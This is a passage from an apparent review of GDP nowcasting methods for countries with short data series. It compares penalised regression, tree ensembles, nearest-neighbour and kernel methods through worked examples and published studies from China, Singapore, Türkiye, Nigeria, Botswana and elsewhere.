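In the overlapping case, lasso puts all the weight on the first indicator because its correlation with GDP growth is 0.02 higher. One new quarter of data, or one revision, can easily reverse a gap that small. If the correlations swap, lasso drops the first indicator and gives the second a coefficient of 0.30, while ridge's coefficients only move from 0.27 and 0.19 to 0.19 and 0.27.

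Lasso and ridge treat similar indicators differently because their penalties have different shapes. Suppose two indicators are identical and together deserve a coefficient of 0.8. Lasso's penalty is proportional to 0.8 whether one indicator takes the full coefficient or each takes 0.4. Ridge's penalty is proportional to 0.64 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so ridge shares the weight equally. The elastic net includes some of ridge's penalty, so it also spreads the weight, though it can still drop an indicator that adds nothing.

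Lasso's flips between indicators do little harm to the nowcast while the indicators move together, because either one gives nearly the same answer. But if electricity holds up in a slump while imports collapse, the nowcast depends on which of them lasso happened to keep. The flips also make it harder for a central bank to explain its nowcast, because an indicator that staff discussed last quarter may be missing from the model this quarter.

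*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes ridge as potentially well suited to a dataset in which several variables measure the same thing. Lasso makes more sense if the forecaster believes that a few indicators matter and the rest are noise. For a dozen indicators of general business activity, ridge seems the better choice.

Ferrara and Simoni combine the two ideas by dropping weak candidates first and applying ridge to the rest. In simulations where many indicators mattered but many others did not, this beat lasso, ridge without the first step, and a regression on principal components (averages that capture the indicators' shared movements). With real data, the first step helped in 2014–2016 and in the 2017–2018 slowdown. In the 2008–2009 recession, a model that used only Google search data and skipped that step tended to be more accurate.

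### How much shrinkage can gain

If the true relationship between indicators and growth is linear, there is a limit to what any penalty can achieve. A penalised linear model that uses the same indicators as least squares cannot get below σ, the minimum RMSE in the estimation-error formula. With T quarters and p indicators, its RMSE relative to least squares is therefore at least

√[(T − p − 1)/(T − 1)].

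With 48 quarters and ten indicators, this is √(37/47), or 0.89. Shrinkage can cut the RMSE by at most about 11%, and that would require removing all the estimation error without adding bias.

The realistic gain is smaller. When indicators are uncorrelated, ridge multiplies every least-squares coefficient by the same fraction. The best fraction reduces the estimation error from V to BV/(B + V), where V = σ²p/(T − p − 1) is the estimation error of least squares and B is the variance of growth that the indicators really explain. The next table applies this formula to 48 quarters of data.

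| Indicators | Largest possible cut in RMSE | Cut if the indicators explain half of growth | Cut if they explain a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| 13 | 15% | 4% | 9% |
| 30 | 40% | 23% | 34% |

"Explain half of growth" here means explain half of its variance. A penalty is hardly worth using with three good indicators, but it is close to essential with 30. Kenya's 11 indicators and 63 quarters of growth data give a ceiling of 9%, or 32% if the forecaster splits each indicator into its three monthly values.

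Ridge can be more useful than the last two columns suggest when indicators are correlated. In the overlapping example, it reduced the sum of the two coefficients by only 9% but the gap between them by 80%. The forecast therefore still responds almost fully to the indicators' shared movement, but much less to the difference between them. If GDP growth depends on what the indicators have in common, as dynamic factor models assume, ridge removes a lot of noise and little signal.

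Another limitation of the table is that few central banks would run least squares on 30 indicators. In practice, they would choose between ridge with 30 indicators and a bridge equation with three or four. Ranking these two with the formula would require knowing how much information the dropped indicators held and how the forecaster chose the ones to keep. Only tests on real data can rank them, and few of those tests include a bridge equation.

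### China and India

The best-known result in favour of ridge comes from China. Zhang, Ni and Xu (2023), in *Nowcasting Chinese GDP in a data-rich environment*, compared several machine-learning algorithms with dynamic factor models, static factor models and MIDAS in a pseudo-real-time test using 89 variables from 1995 to 2020. Ridge had the smallest nowcast errors of all the models and also captured the effects of the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 well.

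China is an emerging economy, but its forecasters have many indicators. The period covers at most 104 quarters, so a least-squares regression on all 89 variables would have an expected RMSE about 2.7 times the minimum. Penalised regression should do well in those conditions. The benchmark was a dynamic factor model, so the result is good evidence that shrinking many coefficients can beat compressing many indicators into factors. The comparison did not include a bridge equation, so it does not show whether either method beats a small regression.

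Cashin and colleagues make the missing comparison, also for China. They started with 166 monthly indicators and dropped those with short histories, leaving 132. They estimated the models on 51 quarters, from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4, then moved the window forward through 13 test quarters ending in 2023Q1. That window is about as long as many developing countries' entire GDP series.

They used lasso to select indicators, then produced nowcasts with lasso, ridge and elastic net. At first the nowcasts were poor, missing the turning points at the height of the pandemic and afterwards. The procedure worked only once they had removed indicators whose coefficients had the wrong sign (for example, a negative coefficient on output). Of the three versions of this rule they tried, the most successful dropped such indicators one at a time and kept more of the others.

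Lasso with that rule had an RMSE of 0.0147, or roughly 1.5 percentage points. The bridge equation's was 0.0166, so lasso's relative RMSE was 0.89. Cashin and colleagues call lasso's result "not significantly better". The bridge equation also benefited from a selection procedure that added one indicator at a time and kept it only if it improved the fit, was statistically significant and had the expected sign.

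Even this small lead may overstate lasso's advantage. Lasso's figure comes from the best of three sign rules judged on the same 13 quarters, and a forecaster in 2019 could not have known which rule would do best. Cashin and colleagues also put back variables that were significant both before and after the pandemic began, which appears to bring information from the test period into the models. The study does support the modest claim that lasso plus economic judgement can match a carefully chosen bridge equation, though the judgement seems to have mattered more than the penalty.

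The evidence from India is less direct. In *A Machine Learning Approach to GDP Nowcasting*, Ghosh and Ranjan (2023) added financial-market data and an index of economic uncertainty to the usual monthly indicators. They report that a hybrid of machine learning and conventional time-series methods improved nowcasts of Indian GDP. They do not name the benchmark in their summary, so it is unclear from that whether the hybrid would beat a bridge equation. The machine-learning methods they highlight are random forests and neural networks, so the study is at most indirect evidence for penalised regression.

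More recent work published by India's central bank kept to linear compression. Roy and Neelima (2025), in *Nowcasting GDP in India*, combined 22 indicators into one factor, weighting each by the strength of its relationship to GDP. They found that adding a second factor, built from the remaining information, made the nowcasts much more accurate, so the first factor had evidently left out something useful. Ridge is another way to keep that information, since it gives every indicator its own coefficient, but Roy and Neelima's finding does not show whether ridge or a second factor works better.

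### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has far more data than the countries with 40 or 60 quarters. In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) used about 70 variables starting in 1990 and tested nine machine-learning models on the 26 quarters from 2017Q1 to 2023Q2. About 108 quarters of data preceded the first nowcast. The benchmarks were a random walk (which repeats the last value), an autoregression with three lags and a dynamic factor model.

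The table gives RMSE relative to the autoregression for seven of the nine models. It reports 2020 separately because those four quarters dominate the overall figures.

| Model | All 26 quarters | 2020 | The other 22 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Ridge | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Principal component regression | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Lasso | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
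| Gated recurrent unit (a neural network) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Elastic net and ridge come out well ahead of lasso overall, but only because of 2020. In the other 22 quarters, lasso was the most accurate of the three. The four quarters of 2020 account for about 81% of lasso's total squared error and only 26% of ridge's. This is what one would expect if lasso had bet on a few indicators and the pandemic had broken their usual relationship with the rest, although four quarters from one crisis are thin evidence for that explanation. (Attolico prints elastic net's overall RMSE as 1.009, but its mean squared error implies 1.29, and the ratios agree with the higher figure.)

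A relative RMSE of 0.37 is a much larger improvement than the 11% ceiling, but the two have different baselines. The ceiling is for a penalised regression relative to least squares on the same indicators, while Attolico's figure is relative to an autoregression with no indicators, so most of the improvement could come from the data and not the penalty. Attolico did not test a bridge equation, which would have used some of the same data. The dynamic factor model did use indicators, but its RMSE over the full period was about 14% higher than the autoregression's, so elastic net's relative RMSE of 0.32 against it is less impressive than it sounds.

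Ridge performs closer to average on US data, which cover many indicators and many quarters. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) ranked methods across three volatile periods of US history. Ridge's nowcasts were much less volatile than those from least squares, as the theory predicts, but it ranked sixth, third and eighth in the three periods and fifth overall. The two best methods were a neural network and a Bayesian vector autoregression, a system of linear equations that also shrinks its coefficients.

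Shrinkage does not help a linear model capture a nonlinear relationship. If a fall in imports hurts growth more than an equal rise helps it, a penalised linear model will miss the difference unless the forecaster suspects it beforehand and builds it into the data, for example by entering rises and falls as separate variables. That doubles the number of coefficients. With more than 100 quarters of data to learn from, the neural network had a slightly lower error than lasso in Singapore's 22 quarters outside 2020.

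## The case for tree ensembles, nearest neighbours and kernel regression

In a bridge equation, a ten-point fall in imports lowers predicted GDP growth ten times as much as a one-point fall. Supporters of nonlinear methods doubt that the real effect is proportional, especially at turning points. In a slump, firms lay off staff and banks stop lending, so output can fall much further than its usual relationship with electricity or imports would imply. Tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour regression and kernel regression can fit a nonlinear relationship without the forecaster specifying its shape in advance.

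### Eight quarters with a bend

The table gives eight invented quarters, with year-on-year growth in percent.

| Quarter | Electricity | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Least squares gives GDP growth = 0.71 + 0.92 × electricity + 0.23 × imports. The fit is good overall, but the line is too steep for the boom and too shallow for the slump. It puts growth at 7.4% in quarter 2, when the actual figure was 6%, and at −2.7% in quarter 6, when it was −4%.

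Suppose the forecaster has two new quarters to nowcast, one weak and one a crash. In the weak quarter, electricity grew by 1% and imports did not grow. In the crash, both fell by 6%, twice as far as in quarter 6. Least squares gives GDP growth of 1.63% for the weak quarter and −6.17% for the crash.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups, known as leaves, and predicts the average growth of the leaf that the new quarter falls into. To choose a split, the algorithm goes through every cut-off on every indicator and adds up the squared errors around the two group averages. Before any split, the squared errors around the overall mean of 3% add up to 80. These are some of the candidates:

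| Split | Squared error after the split |
|---|---|
| Electricity below −2 | 24.0 |
| Electricity below 0 | 13.3 |
| Electricity below 1.5 | 26.7 |
| Imports below −1.5 | 24.0 |
| Imports below 1.5 | 36.8 |

Splitting electricity at zero reduces the error most. Quarters 5 and 6 form one leaf, with average growth of −2%, and the other six quarters form the second, with average growth of 4.67%. The tree therefore nowcasts 4.67% for the weak quarter and −2% for the crash.

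This tree separates out the slump, but crudely. If electricity growth in the weak quarter had been −1% instead of 1%, the nowcast would have dropped by almost seven points. More splits would make the steps smaller, but enough of them would overfit the data by giving every quarter its own leaf and reducing the training error to zero. Forecasters therefore usually set a minimum leaf size. With at least five quarters per leaf, 60 quarters allow at most 12 leaves. The 15 quarters available for the first Mauritius nowcast allow at most three leaves, and therefore two splits, which limits how complicated a relationship the tree can fit.

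A random forest averages many trees, and makes them differ from one another in two ways. The first is bagging: each tree uses a random sample of the quarters, drawn with replacement, so some quarters appear twice and others not at all. The algorithm also offers each split only a random subset of the indicators. Take a forest of two trees with one split each:

- Tree A draws quarter 5 twice and quarter 6 never, and may split only on electricity. It splits at zero, with leaf averages of 0% and 4.67%.
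- Tree B draws quarter 6 twice and quarter 8 never, and may split only on imports. It splits at −1.5, with leaf averages of −4% and 3.83%.

For the weak quarter, the forest predicts 4.25%, the average of 4.67 and 3.83. For the crash, it predicts −2%, the average of 0 and −4.

Averaging many trees reduces the variance of a single tree, which is the main attraction with short series. *Deus ex Machina?* (Bolhuis and Rayner, 2020) also recommends forests for short series because they need almost no tuning. But bagging handles rare events poorly, because the sample used to train each tree can omit them. If only one of 60 quarters was a slump, about 36% of the trees are trained without it. If two were slumps, 13% of the trees are still trained without either. Those trees pull the forest's nowcast towards normal growth whenever a slump returns.

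Boosting adds trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. It starts from the mean, 3%, which leaves errors of −3 in quarter 5, −7 in quarter 6 and between 0 and 3 elsewhere. A one-split tree fitted to those errors again splits electricity growth at zero, and the average error is −5 where electricity fell and 1.67 elsewhere. The forecaster multiplies each tree's output by a fraction called the learning rate before adding it. With a rate of 0.5, the prediction becomes 0.5% for quarters with falling electricity and 3.83% for the rest.

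The second tree separates quarter 6 from the other quarters because the error for quarter 6 is still −4.5. Applying half of that correction lowers its prediction to −1.75%, and the predictions for the other quarters rise slightly. After two trees, the nowcasts are 4.15% for the weak quarter and −1.75% for the crash. A hundred more trees would bring the prediction for quarter 6 close to −4%.

By the second tree, boosting is already fitting a single quarter. This is useful if quarter 6 was a real slump, but harmful if it was a statistical error that the bureau later revised. Small trees and a low learning rate limit the damage, but the forecaster has to choose both from the same few quarters. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn tuned their boosting models over tree depths of 2, 4 and 8. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, but one of depth 8 can have 256, several times the number of quarters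 in most developing countries' GDP series.

### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour regression does without fitted coefficients. The forecaster finds the k past quarters whose indicators are closest to the current ones and averages their growth:

ŷ = (1/k) × Σ yᵢ, summed over the k nearest quarters.

Nearness is usually measured by straight-line distance, after putting the indicators on a common scale. The two in the table have similar enough scales to use as they are. For the weak quarter, the squared distance to quarter 4 is (1 − 2)² + (0 − 0)² = 1. The squared distance is 4 to quarter 7, 5 to quarter 5, and 18 to the next nearest, quarter 1. With k = 3, the nowcast is the average for the three nearest quarters, (4 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2.33%. A central bank can easily explain that number by naming the three quarters.

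For the crash, the three nearest quarters are 6, 5 and 4, so the nowcast is (−4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 0%. Quarter 4, when growth was 4%, hardly resembles a crash, but it is included because k = 3 and there were only two bad quarters.

Bolhuis and Rayner use k-nearest neighbours to illustrate the trade-off between bias and variance. With k = 1, the nowcast copies growth from a single past quarter, including its noise, while with k equal to the sample size, it is the historical mean. If σ² is the variance of growth that the indicators cannot explain, averaging k neighbours adds σ²/k to the expected squared error, even if their indicators match the current quarter's perfectly. Using three neighbours therefore raises the RMSE at least 15% above its minimum of σ. The estimation-error formula for least squares gives the same penalty for a regression on about 12 indicators with 48 quarters of data.

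The neighbours won't match perfectly either, and they get worse as the forecaster adds indicators. Three quarters out of 60 are 5% of the sample. If the indicators are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, a box that captures 5% of past quarters has to cover this much of each indicator's range:

| Indicators | Share of each indicator's range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
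| 11 | 76% |

With Kenya's 11 indicators, "similar" quarters could differ by 75% of the full range on electricity. Real indicators move together, so the true figure is smaller, perhaps closer to the rows for two or five indicators. Still, nearest neighbours suit a forecaster with two or three good indicators far better than one with a dozen.

### Kernel ridge and support vector regression

Kernel regression replaces the sharp line between neighbours and non-neighbours with a measure of similarity that fades with distance. The most common is the radial kernel. With the width used here, it is

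k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−d²/8),

where d is the distance between the new quarter and past quarter i. Two identical quarters have a similarity of 1. At a squared distance of 5 it is 0.54, and at 25 it is 0.04.

Kernel ridge regression gives each past quarter a coefficient αᵢ and predicts

ŷ = ȳ + Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹(y − ȳ).

Here ȳ is mean growth, K is the table of similarities between all pairs of past quarters, I is the identity matrix and λ is the ridge penalty. As in ordinary ridge regression, the coefficients have an exact solution, so only the settings need to be searched for. With λ = 1, the eight coefficients are 0.40, 1.29, 0.55, 0.64, −1.48, −3.44, 0.05 and 0.21.

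The weak quarter is most similar to quarter 4, with a similarity of 0.88, so quarter 4 adds 0.88 × 0.64 = 0.56 points to the mean of 3%. Quarter 5 subtracts 0.79 points, quarter 6 subtracts 0.15, and the other five quarters together add 0.13. The nowcast is therefore 2.75%.

Support vector regression uses the same kind of kernel but charges for errors differently. If w stands for the model's coefficients, it minimises

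½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, |errorᵢ| − ε).

Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than ε. Above ε, the penalty grows linearly with the error, so one extreme quarter has less influence than in ridge regression, which squares errors. The parameter C sets the weight on these errors relative to keeping the coefficients small.

With a band of one percentage point and C = 1, quarters 7 and 8 fall inside the band and drop out of the equation. The nowcast for the weak quarter is 2.66%. Quarters 2, 5 and 6 all get the maximum coefficient, C, so the slump in quarter 6 has no more weight than the mild boom in quarter 2, and the model predicts 1.9% for quarter 6 instead of −4%. A larger C would fix that, but the model would also follow every other unusual quarter more closely. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn tried values from 0.1 to 1,000, and it is hard to tell which is right from a few dozen quarters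 of data.

### A slump deeper than any before

The crash is where the methods really differ.

| Method | Weak quarter (%) | Crash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.63 | −6.17 |
| One-split tree | 4.67 | −2.00 |
| Two-tree forest | 4.25 | −2.00 |
| Boosting, two trees | 4.15 | −1.75 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| Kernel ridge | 2.75 | 2.64 |
| Support vector regression | 2.66 | 2.87 |

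Both indicators fell twice as far as in the worst quarter on record, and every nonlinear method predicts a milder outcome than the −4% of that quarter. Better settings would improve some of these numbers, but for forests and nearest neighbours there is a hard limit. Both produce a weighted average of past outcomes,

ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

If a method's nowcast is a weighted average of past growth rates, it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. When the worst quarter in the training data had growth of −4%, such a method cannot predict −5%, however far electricity and imports fall. Boosting adds trees together, so its nowcast can go slightly beyond past outcomes, but it stops changing once the indicators pass the outermost splits. Some newer forests can extrapolate because they fit a small regression inside each leaf, but each regression then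 uses only a handful of quarters.

Kernel ridge with a radial kernel would have predicted −0.6% for a repeat of quarter 6, but it predicts 2.64% for the crash, which was much worse. The crash is so far from all eight quarters that its similarity to quarter 6 is only 0.11 and its similarity to the rest is practically zero, so the prediction returns to the model's baseline, the historical mean. A wider kernel only means that this happens further from the data. Linear and polynomial kernels don't revert to the mean in this way, although a polynomial kernel can produce absurd values instead.

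An average also cannot exceed the highest value in the training data, so nobody should train a forest or a nearest-neighbour model on the level of GDP. Suppose GDP grows by 1.25% every quarter. Even if the nearest neighbours are the three latest quarters, their average GDP is about 2.5% below the next quarter's, a gap of half a year's growth. Using growth rates avoids the problem in normal times, but not in a record slump.

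This is awkward for the argument about turning points, because a data-scarce country's next slump may well be its worst so far.

### When a bend is worth fitting

Jung (2025), in *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP*, puts the case for nonlinearity in exact form. In this model, GDP growth responds to the indicators with one set of coefficients, β₁, in normal quarters and another, β₂, in a crisis. If a share π of quarters are crises, least squares settles on the average

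β̄ = (1 − π)β₁ + πβ₂,

and its average error in a crisis is (1 − π)(β₂ − β₁) times the average value of the indicators at that time.

For example, suppose each point of electricity growth goes with 0.4 points of GDP growth in normal quarters and 1.2 points in a crisis, and three of 60 quarters (5%) are crises. With no intercept and everything measured from its normal level, least squares gives a coefficient of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.44. If electricity falls by 10% in a crisis, the model predicts a 4.4% fall in GDP, but the actual fall is 12%. The model is almost exactly right in normal quarters, so its average record would give little warning of such a large error.

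However, the proof assumes that a crisis is equally likely whatever the values of the indicators. If that were true, it would be impossible to tell from the indicators which coefficient applied, and the best possible nonlinear model would also use 0.44. Jung concludes that a flexible model can remove the bias, but it can do so only if the crisis can be identified from the indicators, for instance because electricity never falls by 10% at any other time.

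Suppose it does show up, and that electricity is typically four points from its normal level in ordinary quarters and ten points below it in a crisis. The crisis quarters then have more influence on the least-squares fit, because their indicator values are further from normal, and the coefficient rises to about 0.60. The linear model predicts a 6% fall in the crisis instead of the correct 12%. It also overreacts in ordinary quarters, predicting 2.4 points of extra growth instead of 1.6. A nonlinear model could therefore improve the predictions in ordinary quarters as well as in the crisis.

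But a nonlinear method would have to learn the switch from three crisis quarters, and a forecaster who already suspects a switch can add it to a bridge equation with one extra variable. Nonlinear methods should therefore improve nowcasts when the nonlinearity is large, the indicators reveal it, past data contain several examples of it, and nobody knows its shape in advance. Short GDP series usually contain too few examples.

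Jung makes a similar point about variance, and the results support it. The paper's main purpose is to split quarterly GDP into months, but it first predicts quarterly growth from indicators for China, Germany, Britain and the United States, using 60 to 130 quarters of data for each. The test periods include the 2008–2009 recession and the pandemic, which should favour nonlinear models. XGBoost, a popular form of boosting, had a higher RMSE than elastic net in all four countries. With only current-quarter indicators, its RMSE in the United States was 1.8 times that of a standard linear regression. A neural network ranked first in Britain and, with lagged indicators, in Germany, but its advantage over the linear models was not statistically significant in either case. Attolico also found random forests and boosting less accurate overall than penalised regression in Singapore.

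### New Zealand and Türkiye

The empirical case for nonlinear methods dates mostly from 2018 to 2022. The most influential early result came from a New Zealand study by Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi, published in its final form in 2021. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn summarise it as finding that machine-learning algorithms beat a dynamic factor model. That encouraged others to try them, but the result is not evidence for nonlinear methods in particular, because "machine learning" can include lasso and ridge, which are linear. It also does not show whether the algorithms would have beaten a bridge equation.

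Bolhuis and Rayner made a more specific case in a study of Türkiye. They started with 234 series, added transformations and 12 lags of each, and dropped those that were individually only weakly related to growth. They then nowcast quarter-on-quarter growth from 2012 to 2019, retraining the models as they went. Their benchmark was a factor model with three factors. They counted a quarter as volatile if its growth differed from the previous quarter's by more than three percentage points.

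| Method | RMSE, all quarters | RMSE, volatile quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 1.66 | 2.84 |
| Random forest | 1.26 | 2.31 |
| Boosting | 1.29 | 2.11 |
| Support vector machine | 1.36 | 1.73 |
| Equal-weight average of the three | 1.10 | 1.83 |

In quarters when growth was volatile, the support vector machine's RMSE was 39% below the factor model's, which is probably the best evidence that nonlinear methods help in such periods. It was the least accurate of the three models overall, so it must have done worse than the others in calm quarters. The random forest showed the opposite pattern and missed the largest swings, as one would expect of a method that averages past outcomes. Averaging the three models worked better than using any one alone.

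Even so, a country with 234 series is not short of indicators, and the comparison has no bridge equation or penalised regression in it. Bolhuis and Rayner left out ridge, lasso and elastic net deliberately, because they considered them unstable when indicators move outside their past range. That is the same property that lets a linear model predict a record slump. (A later IMF comparison, with a wider choice of models, put lasso and elastic net first for Türkiye.)

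The nonlinear models also improved as the training data grew. Between 2012 and 2019, the forest and boosting gained about 60% in accuracy relative to the factor model, and the support vector machine gained almost 80%. These models were presumably weakest in 2012, when the training series were as short as those of many developing countries are now.

### Sub-Saharan Africa

Barhoumi, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Data Sparsity*, worked with truly scarce data. For each country they tested more than 30 types of model, trained them on the first 85–95% of the quarters, and chose the one with the lowest RMSE on the rest. They published detailed results for two countries.

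| | Nigeria | Botswana |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen model | Boosting | Support vector machine |
| Its RMSE | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Least squares | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| AR(1) | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Random walk | 4.6 | 13.4 |

The margins are very large, but the benchmarks were weak. The AR(1) and the random walk used GDP data from the training period only, so they forecast every test quarter from the same starting point, while the chosen model received new indicator data each quarter. In Nigeria, least squares did much worse than a random walk, which suggests severe overfitting with about ten predictors and fewer than 40 training quarters. The next-best models there were a random forest and least squares with variable selection. Barhoumi and colleagues do not report the RMSE of the latter, which is close to what a central bank would call a bridge equation.

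Nigeria's test period was also only about four quarters long, because its data start in 2011 and 90% of them went into training. Barhoumi and colleagues wanted at least one pandemic quarter in the training data, because one of the predictors was a marker for the pandemic, so the test mostly covers the recovery. For the slump in the second quarter of 2020, the boosting model estimated growth at about −2%, while the official figure was about −6%.

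The example supporters cite most is the Botswana result described by Choi and Iyer. The data start in the second quarter of 2008, and the predictors included diamond exports, electricity, tax revenue, Google searches for the country's name, and GDP in India and the United States, which buy its diamonds. With Botswana's GDP known only up to the first quarter of 2020, the model captured most of the second-quarter slump, estimating growth at −19% against an official figure of −24%.

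It is less clear how much nonlinearity helped. Barhoumi and colleagues tried support vector machines with linear, polynomial and radial kernels but do not specify which performed best. If it was the linear kernel, the successful method was very similar to penalised regression. US GDP, Indian GDP and diamond exports contributed most to the nowcast, so the choice of predictors clearly mattered a lot. A random walk could hardly have had an RMSE of 13.4 points unless the test quarters included the slump, so the researchers probably chose the model partly for its accuracy in the same quarter that made it famous.

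In an earlier version of the project, *A Machine-Learning Approach to Nowcast the GDP in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Barhoumi, Choi and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to the region as a whole. They combined 11 countries that produce about three quarters of the region's output and used ten monthly predictors. All of their machine-learning models beat the random walk, the AR(1) and least squares. One of those models was elastic net, which is linear, so the result supports shrinkage as much as trees or kernels.

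Barhoumi and colleagues warn that a flexible model can learn misleading relationships from only 40 quarters of data. In their sample, the euro area's crisis came around 2012 and Africa's commodity shock in 2015–2016, so for some African countries the models treated weak European business surveys as a sign of strong growth at home. Keeping that indicator would have lowered the models' growth estimates for those countries as Europe recovered from the pandemic. The researchers recommend first choosing predictors by judgement, much as users of bridge equations do.

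Shapley values can also address the complaint that nobody can explain such models. A Shapley value measures a predictor's average effect on the nowcast across all possible combinations of the other predictors. For Nigeria in the third quarter of 2021, the decomposition started from average growth of 2.5%. South African share prices added 0.8 percentage points and Nigeria's business survey added 0.3, while Kenya's survey and the pandemic marker each subtracted 0.2. Smaller contributions brought the nowcast to 4.3%, compared with an official figure of 4.0%. A central bank governor could follow that breakdown, though staff could not reproduce it by hand as they can with a bridge equation.

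### Three estimators on the same quarterly averages

Most of these comparisons change several things at once: the algorithm, the number of indicators and the treatment of missing months. Barlas, Guler Mert and colleagues (2021), in *Big Data Information and Nowcasting*, come much closer to isolating the algorithm. They wrote the bridge equation for Türkiye as

GDP growth = g(quarterly averages of the indicators) + error,

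and estimated g by least squares, by a random forest and by boosting. All three versions used the same 13 indicators, including two built from bank transactions, and the same autoregressive forecasts for the missing months. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the estimator.

The test covered the 19 quarters from the first quarter of 2016 to the third quarter of 2020, a period that included a failed coup, a currency crisis and a pandemic. Turkish GDP is published more than two months after the quarter ends, so each quarter had five monthly nowcasts. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. For the last two columns, lasso first selected the indicators.

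| Nowcast | Least squares | Random forest | Boosting | Least squares after lasso | Random forest after lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.46 | 2.60 | 3.13 | 3.24 | 2.81 |
| 2nd | 3.07 | 2.32 | 2.55 | 2.63 | 2.07 |
| 3rd | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| 4th | 1.42 | 1.74 | 1.83 | 1.28 | 1.73 |
| 5th | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.08 | 1.56 |

The random forest was about 25% more accurate than least squares in the first two nowcasts and 10% more accurate in the third. In the fourth and fifth, least squares was more accurate than both nonlinear versions. If the true relationship were strongly nonlinear, we would expect the forest to do best when the indicators were most complete, but the opposite happened.

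A more likely explanation for the forest's early lead is that it limits the effect of bad inputs. In the first two nowcasts, most inputs were forecasts because official figures such as industrial production had not yet been published for the quarter. Least squares multiplies a bad forecast by its full coefficient, while the forest's output always stays within the range of past growth, which limits how wrong it can be. That is an advantage for countries with long publication delays, but a dynamic factor model handled the same problem better, with errors of 1.92 and 1.85 in those two nowcasts.

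Barlas and colleagues report separate errors for the last ten quarters, from the second quarter of 2018. (They print 2008, but their nowcasts only begin in 2016.) These were the most turbulent quarters of the period, and least squares was still the most accurate model in the later nowcasts. Its error in the fourth nowcast was 1.22 points, against 2.06 for the forest and 1.88 for boosting. Boosting was more accurate in the third nowcast, and in the later nowcasts it came closest of all the models to the 10.3% fall in GDP in the second quarter of 2020. This one quarter gives some support to the claim about turning points.

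Choosing the indicators made more difference in the final nowcast than changing the estimator did. Replacing least squares with a random forest raised the error by 13%. Using lasso to drop the weaker indicators and then running ordinary least squares on the rest cut the error by 26%, to the lowest of any single model.

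## Whether short series favour simple models: simulations and six countries

Supporters of simple models argue that nonlinear methods need more data than a short GDP series contains. If they are right, random forests and support vector machines should improve relative to bridge equations as the series gets longer, and eventually outperform them.

### The effect of length when there are no indicators

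Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether short series favour simple models. They used 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, each cut to 1,000 observations. They fitted every model to the first 18 observations and forecast the 19th, then added the actual value to the training data and forecast the 20th, and so on. They compared five statistical methods, including ARIMA, with five machine-learning methods, including a random forest and penalised linear regression. The statistical methods ranked higher on average with up to 144 observations, while machine learning ranked higher with long series.

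The figure of 144 is the number of observations in the longest series in a 2018 comparison by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, in which simple methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series. Cerqueira and colleagues suspected that machine learning had done worse because the series were so short.

Collecting 144 quarterly observations takes 36 years, and Kenya will not have that many quarters of growth data until the end of 2045. But 144 is not a universal threshold, nor do Cerqueira and colleagues claim that it is. When they forecast the next 18 observations instead of only the next one, machine learning roughly matched the better statistical methods as the series grew but never outperformed them. The differences were also small. In the one-step test, the random forest's average rank over all lengths was 5.39 out of ten, and ARIMA's was 5.26.

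Every model in that test forecast a series using only its own past values. A nowcaster also has indicators, and the effect of a short series may depend on how many indicators there are.

### An artificial economy with 120 indicators

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn compared models that use indicators. They conclude that traditional econometric models tend to nowcast GDP better than machine learning, and that nonlinear algorithms overfit because GDP series are short. Part of their evidence comes from simulated economies, for which they could choose the length of the series.

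In these economies, five hidden factors drive five hidden monthly series, each with some noise of its own, and GDP growth depends only on those series. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn used three versions of the relationship:

- **Linear.** Growth is 1.2 plus a weighted sum of the first three series. Each month of the first series has a weight of 0.5. The weights on the second series are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, counting back from the last month of the quarter, and those on the third are −0.25, −0.2 and −0.3.
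- **Quadratic.** This adds the squares of the second series, with weights of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03.
- **Quadratic with interactions.** This also adds the product of the third and fourth series and the product of the fourth and fifth.

The forecaster observes only 120 monthly indicators, not the five factors themselves. The indicators follow those five factors and three others unrelated to GDP. Each indicator's correlation with GDP growth is between 0.2 and 0.6.

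Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn generated 500 datasets for each version at each of nine lengths, from 40 to 200 quarters. They trained the models on a random 70% of the quarters in each dataset and tested them on the rest, so a 40-quarter series provides only 28 quarters for training.

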